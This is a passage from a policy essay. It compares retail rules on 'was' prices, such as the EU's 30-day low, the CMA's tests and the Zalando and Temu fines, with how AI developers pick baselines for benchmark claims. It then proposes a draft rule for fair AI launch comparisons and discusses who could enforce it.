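EU countries can make exceptions, and these vary. For goods that spoil quickly, Denmark shortens the period to 14 days, while Finland in practice exempts only fresh food, according to EuroCommerce's *Recommendations to improve the interpretation of and compliance with Article 6a* (2024), a joint paper by three retail associations. Guidance from the Luxembourg government describes two more exceptions. If an item has been available for less than 30 days, the shop uses the lowest price since it became available. If the shop cuts a price in several steps, it can keep using the price from before the first cut as the reference price. For example, a coat that goes from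 €100 to €80 and then to €60 can be labelled "40% off". Without this exception, the reference price would be €80 and the discount 25%.

For two years, retailers and consumer groups disagreed about whether shops only had to state the lowest price of the past 30 days or also had to calculate the discount from it. The dispute reached the EU's highest court in a case about a banana advertisement by the German discount supermarket Aldi Süd. Aldi advertised the bananas at €1.29, as a 23% reduction from their last price of €1.69 (Euronews, 2024). It also correctly stated that the lowest price of the past 30 days was €1.29, the same as the "reduced" price.

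In September 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) ruled that shops must calculate a percentage reduction from the 30-day low. They must also use that low as the basis for phrases that stress how good a price is, such as "price highlight". Measured from the 30-day low, the reduction on the bananas was zero. A shop therefore can't advertise a large discount from one price and put the correct reference price in the small print.

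Retailers object that the rule also suppresses honest discounts. Suppose a shop normally charges €100 for an item, sells it for €60 on Black Friday, and offers it for €75 two weeks later. Shoppers save 25% on the usual price, but the shop can't announce a reduction because the 30-day low is €60. EuroCommerce and the other associations note that Black Friday, Cyber Monday and the Christmas sales all fall close together, so one deep discount can prevent a shop from announcing the next. They have a commercial interest in looser rules, but their arithmetic is right. A 30-day low usually understates the normal price, just as the highest of several published scores overstates a rival's typical performance. The EU accepted this bias against the seller to get a baseline that is harder to manipulate.

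The formula also covers only a shop's own earlier prices for goods. It does not cover services, digital content, or comparisons with competitors' prices or a manufacturer's recommended price. According to Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked*, a law firm's guide, general EU law on unfair commercial practices covers these comparisons, so authorities have to show that each one misleads consumers and affects what they buy. A shop that can no longer use an inflated "was" price might therefore switch to an inflated recommended price. However, a Munich court ruled that three of Amazon's offers from October 2024 were illegal because they advertised discounts from recommended prices, as heise online's *Amazon must label special offers more transparently* reports.

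### British tests of time and sales

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has proposed numerical tests for whether a former price was genuine. It set them out in a case against the mattress retailer Emma Sleep, which was due to go to trial in June 2026. *When does a discount become deceptive?*, an analysis by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes two conditions. The shop must not offer the "now" price for longer than it offered the "was" price, and it must sell at least one unit at the "was" price for every two at the "now" price.

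The sales test would catch a shop that leaves a high price in place for weeks while nobody buys. However, whether a shop passes depends on how strongly customers respond to a discount. In one of Oxera's examples, two products each sell 1,000 units a month at £1,000. When the price falls to £500, one sells 1,400 units and passes the test, while the other sells 3,500 and fails, even though both "was" prices were equally genuine.

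Competition makes the problem worse. Oxera imagines a small retailer that sells ten units a month at £1,000, cuts its price to £800, and sells 400 units because customers switch from its competitors. Its ratio of discounted to full-price sales is 40 to 1, although £1,000 was the price everyone charged. If the competitors had matched the cut, the retailer might have passed. A shop can't be sure in advance that it will comply, because the result depends partly on what other shops do.

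The next table applies each rule to the headphones that went from €100 to €140 for a day and then to €105.

| Rule | Permitted reference price | Result for "25% off" |
|---|---|---|
| US guides | A price the shop regularly offered for a substantial period | False, because one day is too short |
| EU Article 6a | The lowest price of the past 30 days | Not allowed, because €105 is above the low of €100 |
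| CMA's proposed tests | A price that lasted as long as the sale and had at least half as many sales | Fails from the second day of the sale, or sooner if too few people paid €140 |
| True normal price | Any, if the label also shows the most common price | Not banned by the label rule itself, but the label must also show €100 |

All four rules deal with the one-day increase, but they treat the sofa differently. Under the US guides, lawyers could argue whether two weeks at $1,399 was a "reasonably substantial period". The CMA's time test would allow at most two weeks at $599. If the shop had also charged $599 just before the two weeks at $1,399, the EU rule would prevent it from announcing a price reduction.

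### Compliance in the EU

The EU rule applied from May 28, 2022, but many countries were late to adopt it. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), only five had passed complete laws by the November 2021 deadline, and the last finished in May 2024.

The Commission and national authorities have twice run "sweeps", which check Black Friday discounts across many countries at once. In 2022, the Commission and 13 national authorities followed the prices of 16,000 products on 176 websites for a month. ICPEN's *Consumer Protection* reports that they found breaches on at least 43% of the websites. More than half of the products had a discount announcement, and 23% of those announcements clearly broke the rule.

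In November 2025, authorities from 25 countries checked 314 online traders. The European Commission's *EU check reveals misleading sales practices online* (2026) reports that 30% of the traders had calculated or presented their discounts incorrectly.

The breach rates of 43% in the first sweep and 30% in the second can't be compared directly. Authorities checked different traders in more countries the second time, and either group may have included more of the traders they already suspected. The share of sites with at least one breach also depends on how many discounts the authorities check on each. If a site gets one discount in 50 wrong, checking ten discounts will find a breach about 18% of the time, and checking 45 will find one about 60% of the time. The 2022 sweep covered an average of about 90 products per site, which gave authorities many chances to find an error.

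The legal position had also changed. Some countries had not yet adopted the rule in November 2022, and the Aldi ruling in 2024 settled that showing a correct 30-day price next to a wrongly calculated percentage was a breach. Measuring a trend would require authorities to apply the same test to the same kind of sample each year. The sweeps do show that breaches were still common more than three years after the rule took effect.

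The second sweep also found problems with price comparisons outside the 30-day rule. Of the traders checked, 34% displayed such comparisons, and 60% of those (about one in five of all traders checked) didn't clearly explain where the reference price came from.

Poland adopted the EU rule in 2023, but large fines did not follow until January 2026. That month the country's consumer authority, UOKiK, fined the fashion retailer Zalando 30,945,000 złoty and the company behind the shopping platform Temu 5,910,900 złoty. Bird & Bird's *Poland's first UOKiK fines for price reductions* converts these to about €7.1 million and €1.35 million.

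UOKiK found that Zalando at first omitted the 30-day low in many places. Once it began showing it, Zalando repeatedly changed the stated low while the selling price stayed the same, which made the discount look larger. It also displayed reductions from an "initial" or "regular" price. One customer complained of buying shoes for 130 złoty and seeing them the next day for 255 złoty, supposedly 20% off a 30-day low of 319 złoty. If the complaint is accurate, the true low was at most 130 złoty, and the "discounted" price was nearly twice that.

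Temu sometimes omitted the lowest earlier price, sometimes gave the wrong one, and sometimes gave one that was correct for only one size or colour of a product. It corrected its website during the investigation, but UOKiK says Zalando continued the disputed practices despite repeated warnings. Both companies could appeal, and Notes from Poland's *Poland fines Zalando and Temu €8.8m over discount manipulation* (2026) reports that Zalando planned to. UOKiK had six more cases open, against companies including Sephora and Media Markt, and had sent more than 70 informal warnings.

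These cases show that a formula alone doesn't make price claims easy to check. Article 6a specifies which price to use, but customers rarely know what a shop charged three weeks ago. Checking whether the stated low is true requires recording prices every day, and the authorities did this for only a small share of shops. The Commission now wants the power to fine companies itself for serious breaches of consumer law, according to Retail-News' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a report on its plans from November 2026.

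### The effect on prices

Fewer fake discounts would not help shoppers much if shops raised prices in response. In 2026, Reinhold Kesler and Alexander Rasch, economists at the Düsseldorf Institute for Competition Economics (DICE), examined whether this happened, using archived Amazon product pages and price data from Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. DICE's *EU Discount Regulation Leads to Higher Prices* summarises the results.

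Kesler and Rasch used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how prices changed in EU countries after the rule took effect, then subtracted the change over the same period in countries without the rule:

effect = (EU after − EU before) − (non-EU after − non-EU before)

For example, if prices rose by 6% in France and 4.5% in the United States, the rule's estimated effect would be an increase of 1.5 percentage points. Subtracting the American increase removes the effect of anything that raised prices equally in both countries.

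Advertised discounts roughly halved, falling by about 16 percentage points. Average selling prices rose by 1% to 2%, and the number of price cuts fell by about 10%. The effects were strongest in France, where Amazon's sellers had mostly followed the rule, and in product categories where discounts had been especially important.

Advertised discounts fell partly because the baseline changed. Suppose a seller advertises a €100 item as 33% off a list price of €150. If the item's lowest price in the previous 30 days was €120, the seller now has to advertise it as 17% off. The shopper still pays €100 but sees a smaller discount, as the EU intended.

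The higher selling prices and less frequent price cuts are drawbacks of the law. Kesler and Rasch explain them with a model in which advertised discounts also intensify competition, because a large discount draws customers away from other sellers. If the law reduces the discount sellers can advertise, a price cut attracts fewer customers, and sellers make fewer cuts. This resembles Pitofsky's argument that policing discounts would weaken price competition. The FTC seems to have been wrong that shoppers ignore reference prices, but its concern about discount stores may have been justified.

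Retailers make the same case. Handelsverband Bayern, a Bavarian retail association, cites a study by a Cologne research institute, which found that the rule harms both shops and consumers. The study deserves less weight than the Amazon data because it was commissioned by the German retail federation, which wants the rule changed.

The estimate of 1% to 2% depends on the assumption that, without the rule, EU prices would have moved in parallel with those in Britain and America. The rule took effect during the high inflation of 2022, when energy and other costs rose at different rates in different countries, and a fairly small difference in those rates could produce an effect of this size. The stronger results in France and in discount-heavy categories make the rule a more likely cause, since general inflation would not obviously follow that pattern. The data come from a single platform, where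 sellers compete unusually closely, so the effect in ordinary shops could be smaller.

Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show whether shoppers are worse off. They pay €1 or €2 more on a €100 purchase, but some no longer buy things they wanted only because of a fake discount, and others keep looking and find a better offer. Average selling prices don't capture these benefits, and neither does DICE's conclusion that consumers pay for transparency through higher prices.

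## Rules that could constrain baseline choice in AI reporting

The retail rules on "was" prices translate into three possible rules for AI developers:

- A fixed-baseline rule, based on the EU's 30-day low, would make developers measure any claimed gain against the best comparable score published in a set period. The EU uses the lowest price, but this rule uses the highest score, because a high baseline inflates a discount and a low one inflates a gain.
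- A genuine-baseline rule, based on the US pricing guides, would make developers run the baseline under its own recommended settings.
- A disclosure rule, based on the "true normal price" label, would allow any baseline if the developer also showed a standard one beside it.

The next table applies them to three of the claims discussed above.

| Claim | Fixed baseline | Genuine baseline | Disclosure |
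|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 beats Sonnet 5 by 60.3 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 4.2 points, over Opus 5.5 | 60.3 points | 60.3 points, with 4.2 beside it |
| GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 33.5 points on OpenAI's browser-flaw test | No outside scores to use | 27.5 points, with fewer turn limits for Sol | No outside scores to use |
| Grok 3 beats o3-mini by 6.7 points on AIME 2025 | 6.7 points | 6.7 points | 6.7 points |

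The Grok 3 claim complies with all three rules. Its baseline was a strong rival's ordinary score, and the inflation came from scoring xAI's own model with a 64-sample vote. Retail rules don't address this kind of inflation because they regulate only the "was" price, and the sale price is what the customer pays. An AI developer also decides how to test the new model, so a rule for AI has to cover both sides of the comparison. In the decomposition, a fixed baseline limits the choice of B\* and a genuine baseline limits *u*, but only a matched budget limits *a*.

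Each rule also has a weakness. A strict fixed-baseline rule would stop Anthropic from telling Sonnet 5 customers how much they would gain by switching. A genuine-baseline rule doesn't prevent comparisons with weak rivals, and some models have no good recommended settings. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, did better with meaningless placeholder text than with its default prompt. A disclosure rule keeps the most information, but it depends on readers noticing the second number, and the retail evidence on whether they do is mixed. Combining the rules looks more promising. Developers could keep any comparison they like, but they would have to show a fixed baseline next to it, tested under genuine and matched conditions.

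### Comparison rules in the computer industry

Benchmark owners already set rules for how hardware and database companies compare results. SPEC, which publishes speed tests for computers, has something close to a disclosure rule. Its CPU 2026 benchmark produces a standard "base" score and a "peak" score that allows more tuning. A company that publishes measured results must include the base score, but it may publish an estimated peak score without a base estimate.

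SPEC also requires companies to state the basis of a comparison, the source of the other scores and the date they retrieved those scores. Companies don't have to update a claim if someone later publishes a better result, and they can choose the group they compare themselves with. In one of SPEC's examples, a company claims the best result among computers with Art Deco paint, which may be silly but doesn't by itself break the rules.

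MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* cover tests that measure how fast computers train and run AI models. Companies may compare an MLPerf result only with a compatible one, and they must point out differences such as the number of chips. They must label a result "unverified" if MLCommons, the industry group that owns the tests, has not reviewed it. Anyone can report a violation, and the company must take the claim down within three business days of MLCommons' notice. MLCommons can also criticise the company publicly or bar it from submitting results.

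The Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC), which runs database benchmarks, has used its rules against large companies. In 2009, it fined Oracle over advertisements claiming that "Sun + Oracle is Faster" than a published IBM result (TPC, *Transaction Processing Performance Council Reprimands Oracle Corporation*, 2009). It also accused Nvidia, which had claimed to be 37 times faster than the previous record holder, of altering the test and not submitting official results (BigDATAwire, *TPC Accuses Nvidia of Violating Rules in Benchmark Test*, 2021). Nvidia denied wrongdoing but said it was working with the TPC to submit official results.

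These penalties are small. TPC (2019) sets a maximum fine of $10,000 per infraction, which is trivial for a company of Oracle's size, and the TPC can fine or expel only its own members. Bad publicity probably matters more. The SPEC and MLCommons rules also lack the main element of a fixed-baseline rule, which is a requirement that a company compare itself with its strongest rival.

### Comparator doses in drug trials

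When a drug company pays for a trial of its drug against a competitor's, it can influence the competitor's dose. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined such trials of newer schizophrenia drugs. They hid the drug names and doses in the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials and asked two physicians which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians judged that 27 (90%) favoured the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid.

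The doses may explain part of this. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses only added side effects. Its manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in some trials, while competitors consistently used more, and some trials allowed up to 12 mg. Trials of olanzapine often capped the dose at 15 mg, although 20 mg was the most effective. A rival drug can therefore do badly because its dose is too high or too low. Effort settings for AI models can also be too high, since Opus 5 did worse on some coding tests at "max" than at "high".

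Heres and colleagues stress that most of the flaws were subtle and that they can't prove any of them changed a result. Company-funded trials often had better methods than independent ones, and some independent trials had only nine patients per group. For dosing, they suggest asking the competitor which dose and schedule suit its drug, or naming the independent experts who chose them. They also suggest letting regulators see the plan before the trial starts. AI developers could copy the first idea with little effort by asking rivals which settings to use.

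Pooling trials from different sponsors can also help. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants. Its ranking was at least consistent, with olanzapine more effective than risperidone and both more effective than quetiapine.

### How often researchers followed registered plans

Medical researchers are also expected to register a trial by publicly recording its main outcome before they enrol patients. Readers can then see whether the researchers later switched to a more flattering outcome. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* reviewed 27 studies of this problem. In the median study, the published main outcome differed from the registered one in 31% of trials.

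Requiring researchers to register trials in advance didn't ensure that they did. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* checked five psychiatry journals with this requirement. Of 181 trials covered by the requirement, 21 had no registration. Researchers registered another 61 after the trial began, about half of them at least a year late.

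Some outcome switches have good scientific reasons, but the overall pattern is suspicious. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 389 trials in which a third had changed a registered main outcome, and those trials reported larger effects than the others. In an earlier study, 19 of the 23 changes that the researchers could assess favoured a statistically significant result. Trial reports also often fail to disclose changes. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites a check of 67 trials in five leading medical journals, whose reports left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing the additions.

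An AI developer could register its planned comparisons by giving an independent tester a sealed list of benchmarks, rivals and settings before the final evaluation, then publishing the list at launch. Readers could then see which planned comparisons were missing from the launch table, which outsiders can't see now. Experience with clinical trial registration suggests that many developers would depart from their lists, so someone would have to check the table against the list. Registration also wouldn't make the comparison fair, since a drug company can register a trial that gives a rival's drug at a bad dose and then follow its plan exactly.

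### A draft rule

The following rule combines the three retail models with a matched budget and with the idea of consulting the competitor.

1. The rule applies when a developer publicly claims that a new model beats another model, or the state of the art, on a named benchmark.
2. The developer must show the gain over a standard baseline at least as prominently as any other gain. It may add other comparisons if it states each model's settings and cost per task.
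3. The standard baseline is the eligible model with the highest published score on the same version of the benchmark. A model is eligible if customers could buy or download it at any time in the 90 days before the announcement. The developer may leave out rivals' models that are less than 14 days old, but not its own.
4. An independent tester runs the new model and the baseline at least five times each on the same tasks. Each model uses the software and settings that its own developer recommends, and their costs per task must be within 10% of each other.
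5. Before the final test, the tester sends the baseline's developer the planned settings for its model, without revealing who is launching what. That developer has five working days to suggest better settings at the same cost. The tester tries both versions on separate practice tasks and keeps the better one.
6. The developer publishes the gain with its margin of error and the date of the comparison. It can't claim that the new model is better if the margin includes zero.
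7. The baseline's developer may publish a short reply beside the claim. If the tester confirms an error, the developer must correct it within three working days.

Suppose a company launches a model called Kestrel 3 and tests it on a benchmark with 500 programming tasks. The launch table compares Kestrel 3 with its predecessor and Rival A but leaves out Rival B, which went on sale five weeks earlier with a published score of 72%.

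| | Launch table | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel 3 | 78% at $4 per task | 75% at $2 per task |
| Kestrel 2 | 58% at $1 per task | 63% at $2 per task |
| Rival A | 66% at $1 per task | Not required |
| Rival B | Left out | 73% at $2 per task |
| Gain over predecessor | 20 points | 12 points |
| Lead over strongest rival in the table | 12 points | 2 points |

Before the rule, the company announces that Kestrel 3 "beats the competition by 12 points". Under the rule, the lead falls to two points, with three of the lost points due to Kestrel 3's smaller budget and seven to the stronger baseline. Suppose the difference between the two models' success rates has a standard deviation of 30 points from task to task. With 500 tasks, the standard error of the lead is then 30/√500, or about 1.3 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 2.6 points, which is larger than the lead. The company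 can therefore no longer say that Kestrel 3 is better than Rival B. It can say that the two scored about the same at $2 per task, and that Kestrel 3 scored 12 points above Kestrel 2, which it paid the tester to include.

The right of reply can decide the result. Suppose the tester had planned a short output limit that would have held Rival B to 70%, but Rival B's developer asked for a longer one. Without that request, Kestrel 3 would have led by five points, well outside the margin of error.

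Researchers have already proposed parts of this rule. Tu and colleagues recommend matched budgets, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding good settings for each model, and Zhang and colleagues want developers to disclose the test software. Oh proposes that authors report how many tasks a model wins, that reviewers check whether the wording of a claim fits the evidence, and that leaderboards show confidence intervals. The proposal to consult the competitor comes from medicine. The 90-day window, the compulsory standard baseline and the right of reply are extrapolations from retail law, medicine and MLPerf, and nobody appears to have proposed them for AI launch tables.

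### Where the comparison with prices fails

Unlike a price, a benchmark score contains an error, so the highest published score tends to be too high. Suppose ten rival models all have a true score of 70, and each published score has a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the ten will average 73.1. A new model with a true score of 72 is better than all of them but will usually appear about a point worse than the record. The draft rule avoids this by using published scores only to choose the baseline model, then testing that model again. That model will average 70 on the new test, so the measured gain will average the correct two points.

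Retesting leaves a smaller error in the other direction, because the weaker model sometimes gets the higher published score by luck. If two rivals have true scores of 70 and 69, with the same standard errors as before, this happens about 36% of the time, so the retested baseline averages 69.6, or 0.4 points below the better rival's true score. Without a retest, the higher published score averages 70.7, which is 0.7 points too high.

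If nobody can pay for new tests, taking the median of existing scores is a cheaper way to reduce the error. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Upends Discount Pricing with New Reference Price Rule* (2026) reports that Amazon calculates a product's "typical price" as the median non-promotional price that customers paid over 90 days. Amazon also excludes sales during peak events, so one deep discount doesn't lower the reference price. Launch tables and system cards gave Opus 5 scores of 68.3%, 74.0%, 75.4% and 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0. Under a median rule, a developer who preferred 68.3% as the baseline would have to use 74.7%, which is more than six points higher.

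A median can't correct for different test conditions, however. Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta reported 50.3%. The median of 38.6% doesn't describe any test that either company ran. Copied scores are also a problem, since the same test may count twice.

Models and benchmarks also change. If a developer withdraws a model or updates it under the same name, nobody can repeat the old test, so the tester would have to use an archived score and label it clearly. When a benchmark is replaced, SPEC's method uses a system tested on both versions as a bridge. Fable 5.1 could serve as the bridge for Artificial Analysis's index, because it scored 65.7 on version 4.1.1 and 53 on version 4.3. Astra's 61.2 on the older version would become 49.4 if it fell in the same proportion, or 48.5 if it fell by the same number of points. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the newer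 version, about nine points above either estimate, although the raw scores put Astra ahead by three. SPEC allows such comparisons only if the company makes clear that they are approximate, because a different bridge could give a different answer.

Safety claims need different baselines. For a claim that a model behaves better, the most demanding baseline is the lowest earlier rate of misbehaviour. Under a rule requiring that baseline, Anthropic would have had to compare Mythos 5.2's sandbox result with Opus 5.5's, which was nearly identical, and could have added Mythos 5's, which was much worse. A claim that a model adds little danger looks stronger when the baseline is a strong recent model, so the rule should require a comparison with an older model or with people working without AI.

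The relevant end of the margin of error depends on the claim. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the uncertainty interval for the ratio of the success rate with language models to the rate without them ran from about 0.2 to 2.8. Someone who claims that the models help scientists should have to show that the lower end is above 1, while a claim that they add little danger should require an acceptably low upper end, which 2.8 may not be.

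Drug researchers have a similar problem when they try to show that a new drug is about as good as an old one. Heres and colleagues criticise trials that accepted just over 60% of the older drug's effect as equivalent. A developer could define "similarly safe" just as loosely, and the losses would compound over successive releases if each model were compared with the one before it. A safety rule therefore needs a narrow margin, set in advance, and a reference model that doesn't change with each release.

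### Who could enforce the rule

| Enforcer | Means of enforcement | Reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences | Rejecting papers | Research papers, but few launch pages | Reviewers' time |
| Benchmark owners and leaderboards | Control of the benchmark's name and ranking | Anyone who cites that benchmark | New tests of each model |
| Large purchasers and sales platforms | Contracts and product listings | Developers who want their business | Staff and some testing |
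| Advertising regulators | Orders and penalties | Misleading claims by any company | A slow investigation for each case |
| AI regulators | Penalties under AI laws | Mostly large developers and serious risks | New powers and expert staff |

The easiest step would be for conferences to add a question about how authors chose and tuned their baselines. Oh argues that individual authors won't give up bold claims while their competitors keep making them, so the venue has to set the rule. However, a conference's rules wouldn't apply to the claims a company makes on its launch page.

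Benchmark owners are probably the best starting point for constraining commercial claims. They already control the test versions and can attach conditions to the use of a benchmark's name, as MLPerf does. Each owner's reach is limited, though, because developers mostly highlight different benchmarks from one another, as Baack and colleagues found. A company could also avoid an owner's rules by creating its own test. And owners may have to police companies they depend on as members or customers.

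Amazon enforces pricing rules on its platform without a court. Since April 2026, sellers have had to show that another retailer recently offered the product at its list price, or that Amazon customers have paid it. Sellers who can't show this may lose the right to advertise their price as a discount, though they can still charge what they like. Cloud companies that sell models from several developers could apply a similar rule to improvement claims on their product pages. Government departments and other large buyers could ask for the standard comparison in their tenders. These companies and buyers would need few new powers, but a developer who didn't want their business could ignore them.

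Advertising regulators have the widest reach and could treat a breach of an industry rule as evidence that a claim misleads, but they can investigate only a few cases. AI regulators could more easily require the safety version of the rule, because they already receive developers' risk assessments. Existing AI laws would probably need amending before regulators could police ordinary coding scores.

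An experiment on deceptive pricing suggests that enforcers should audit claims themselves rather than rely on complaints. In *Unfair commercial practices in a pit market*, Bogliacino, Charris and colleagues (2022) ran simulated markets for holiday packages with 400 people in Spain and Germany. Sellers could use false discounts, false best-price guarantees or hidden charges, and they cheated 62% of the time. When each seller had a 20% chance of an audit, with a fine for cheating, the rate fell by 16 percentage points. When buyers could punish sellers by reporting them together, the rate fell by only seven points, which could have been chance, and 40% of the reported sellers had not cheated.

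The audits also led sellers to use fewer best-price guarantees, which are easy to check, and more discounts and hidden charges. AI developers might react to a rule on named benchmarks by making vaguer claims, such as "our most intelligent model". The experiment involved individuals in a laboratory, so companies with legal departments may behave differently. Its results are still a reason to check rivals' complaints before acting on them and to audit a random sample of claims.

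### Objections to the rule

The draft rule would be expensive for small groups. In the Kestrel example, each model costs 500 × 5 × $2, or $5,000, to test, so the three models cost $15,000 before the tester's fee. A large developer could easily afford that, but Dang and Ngo trained Open-RS3 for $42, so the test would cost over 350 times as much as the training. Mathematics benchmarks with a few dozen questions are much cheaper to run, but the tester's fee could still stop students from publishing.

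Requiring small AI groups to label their results is better than exempting them completely. SPEC lets researchers publish results that don't meet its requirements if they clearly mark them, for example with "(nc)" for non-compliant. Small AI groups could run the baseline themselves, publish their code and mark the result as not independently tested. They should still have to name the strongest eligible model, since looking it up takes little effort.

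Developers might also publish fewer comparisons. The EU's pricing rule seems to have reduced the number of price cuts, and a developer who can't advertise a 12-point lead may decide not to mention its rivals at all. Losing that information would matter because, as Reuel and colleagues found, most published scores already have no second source to check them against. The most restrictive rules could make this worse. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines*, which cover a safety benchmark for chatbots, ban anyone from publishing unofficial results. This stops developers from advertising a flattering practice run, but it would also stop an outside researcher who used the benchmark from reporting a serious weakness. The draft rule applies only to developers' claims about their own new models, so it wouldn't restrict critics or independent testers.

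Some developers would try to exploit the comparison period. If the rule counted only scores published in the past 90 days, it would exclude a four-month-old record even if customers could still buy the model. The draft therefore counts models that were on sale during the period, whatever the date of their scores. The 14-day exemption creates another gap. Four developers launched models in the first days of September 2026, and none would have had to compare its model with the other three. Without the exemption, however, a developer might have to repeat its tests whenever a rival launched a model the day before. A rule can probably do no more than have developers date their claims and let independent testers add the missing comparisons later.

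Oh's work points to another problem with comparing every new model to the leader. On the ten leaderboards in that study, the gap between first and second place ranged from 0.08% to 1.87%, and on the language-model exam MMLU, the rankings were least reliable among the top ten models. Oh therefore warns reviewers against routinely asking authors to "add more baselines" or beat the latest record, since this can push researchers to chase tiny leads. Under the draft rule, many claims would become "no clear difference". That would be accurate, but conferences should not treat it as a reason to reject a useful method.

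Finally, informed readers may already discount developers' claims, but those who see only two scores can't tell how much to discount each one. Professional buyers often run their own tests, and critics such as Maier and Marie examine launch tables within days. If other readers halve every reported gain, they will read an honestly reported 10-point gain as 5 points and a 10-point gain inflated to 20 as 10. Discounting every claim equally penalises honest developers and gives the others a reason to keep inflating.
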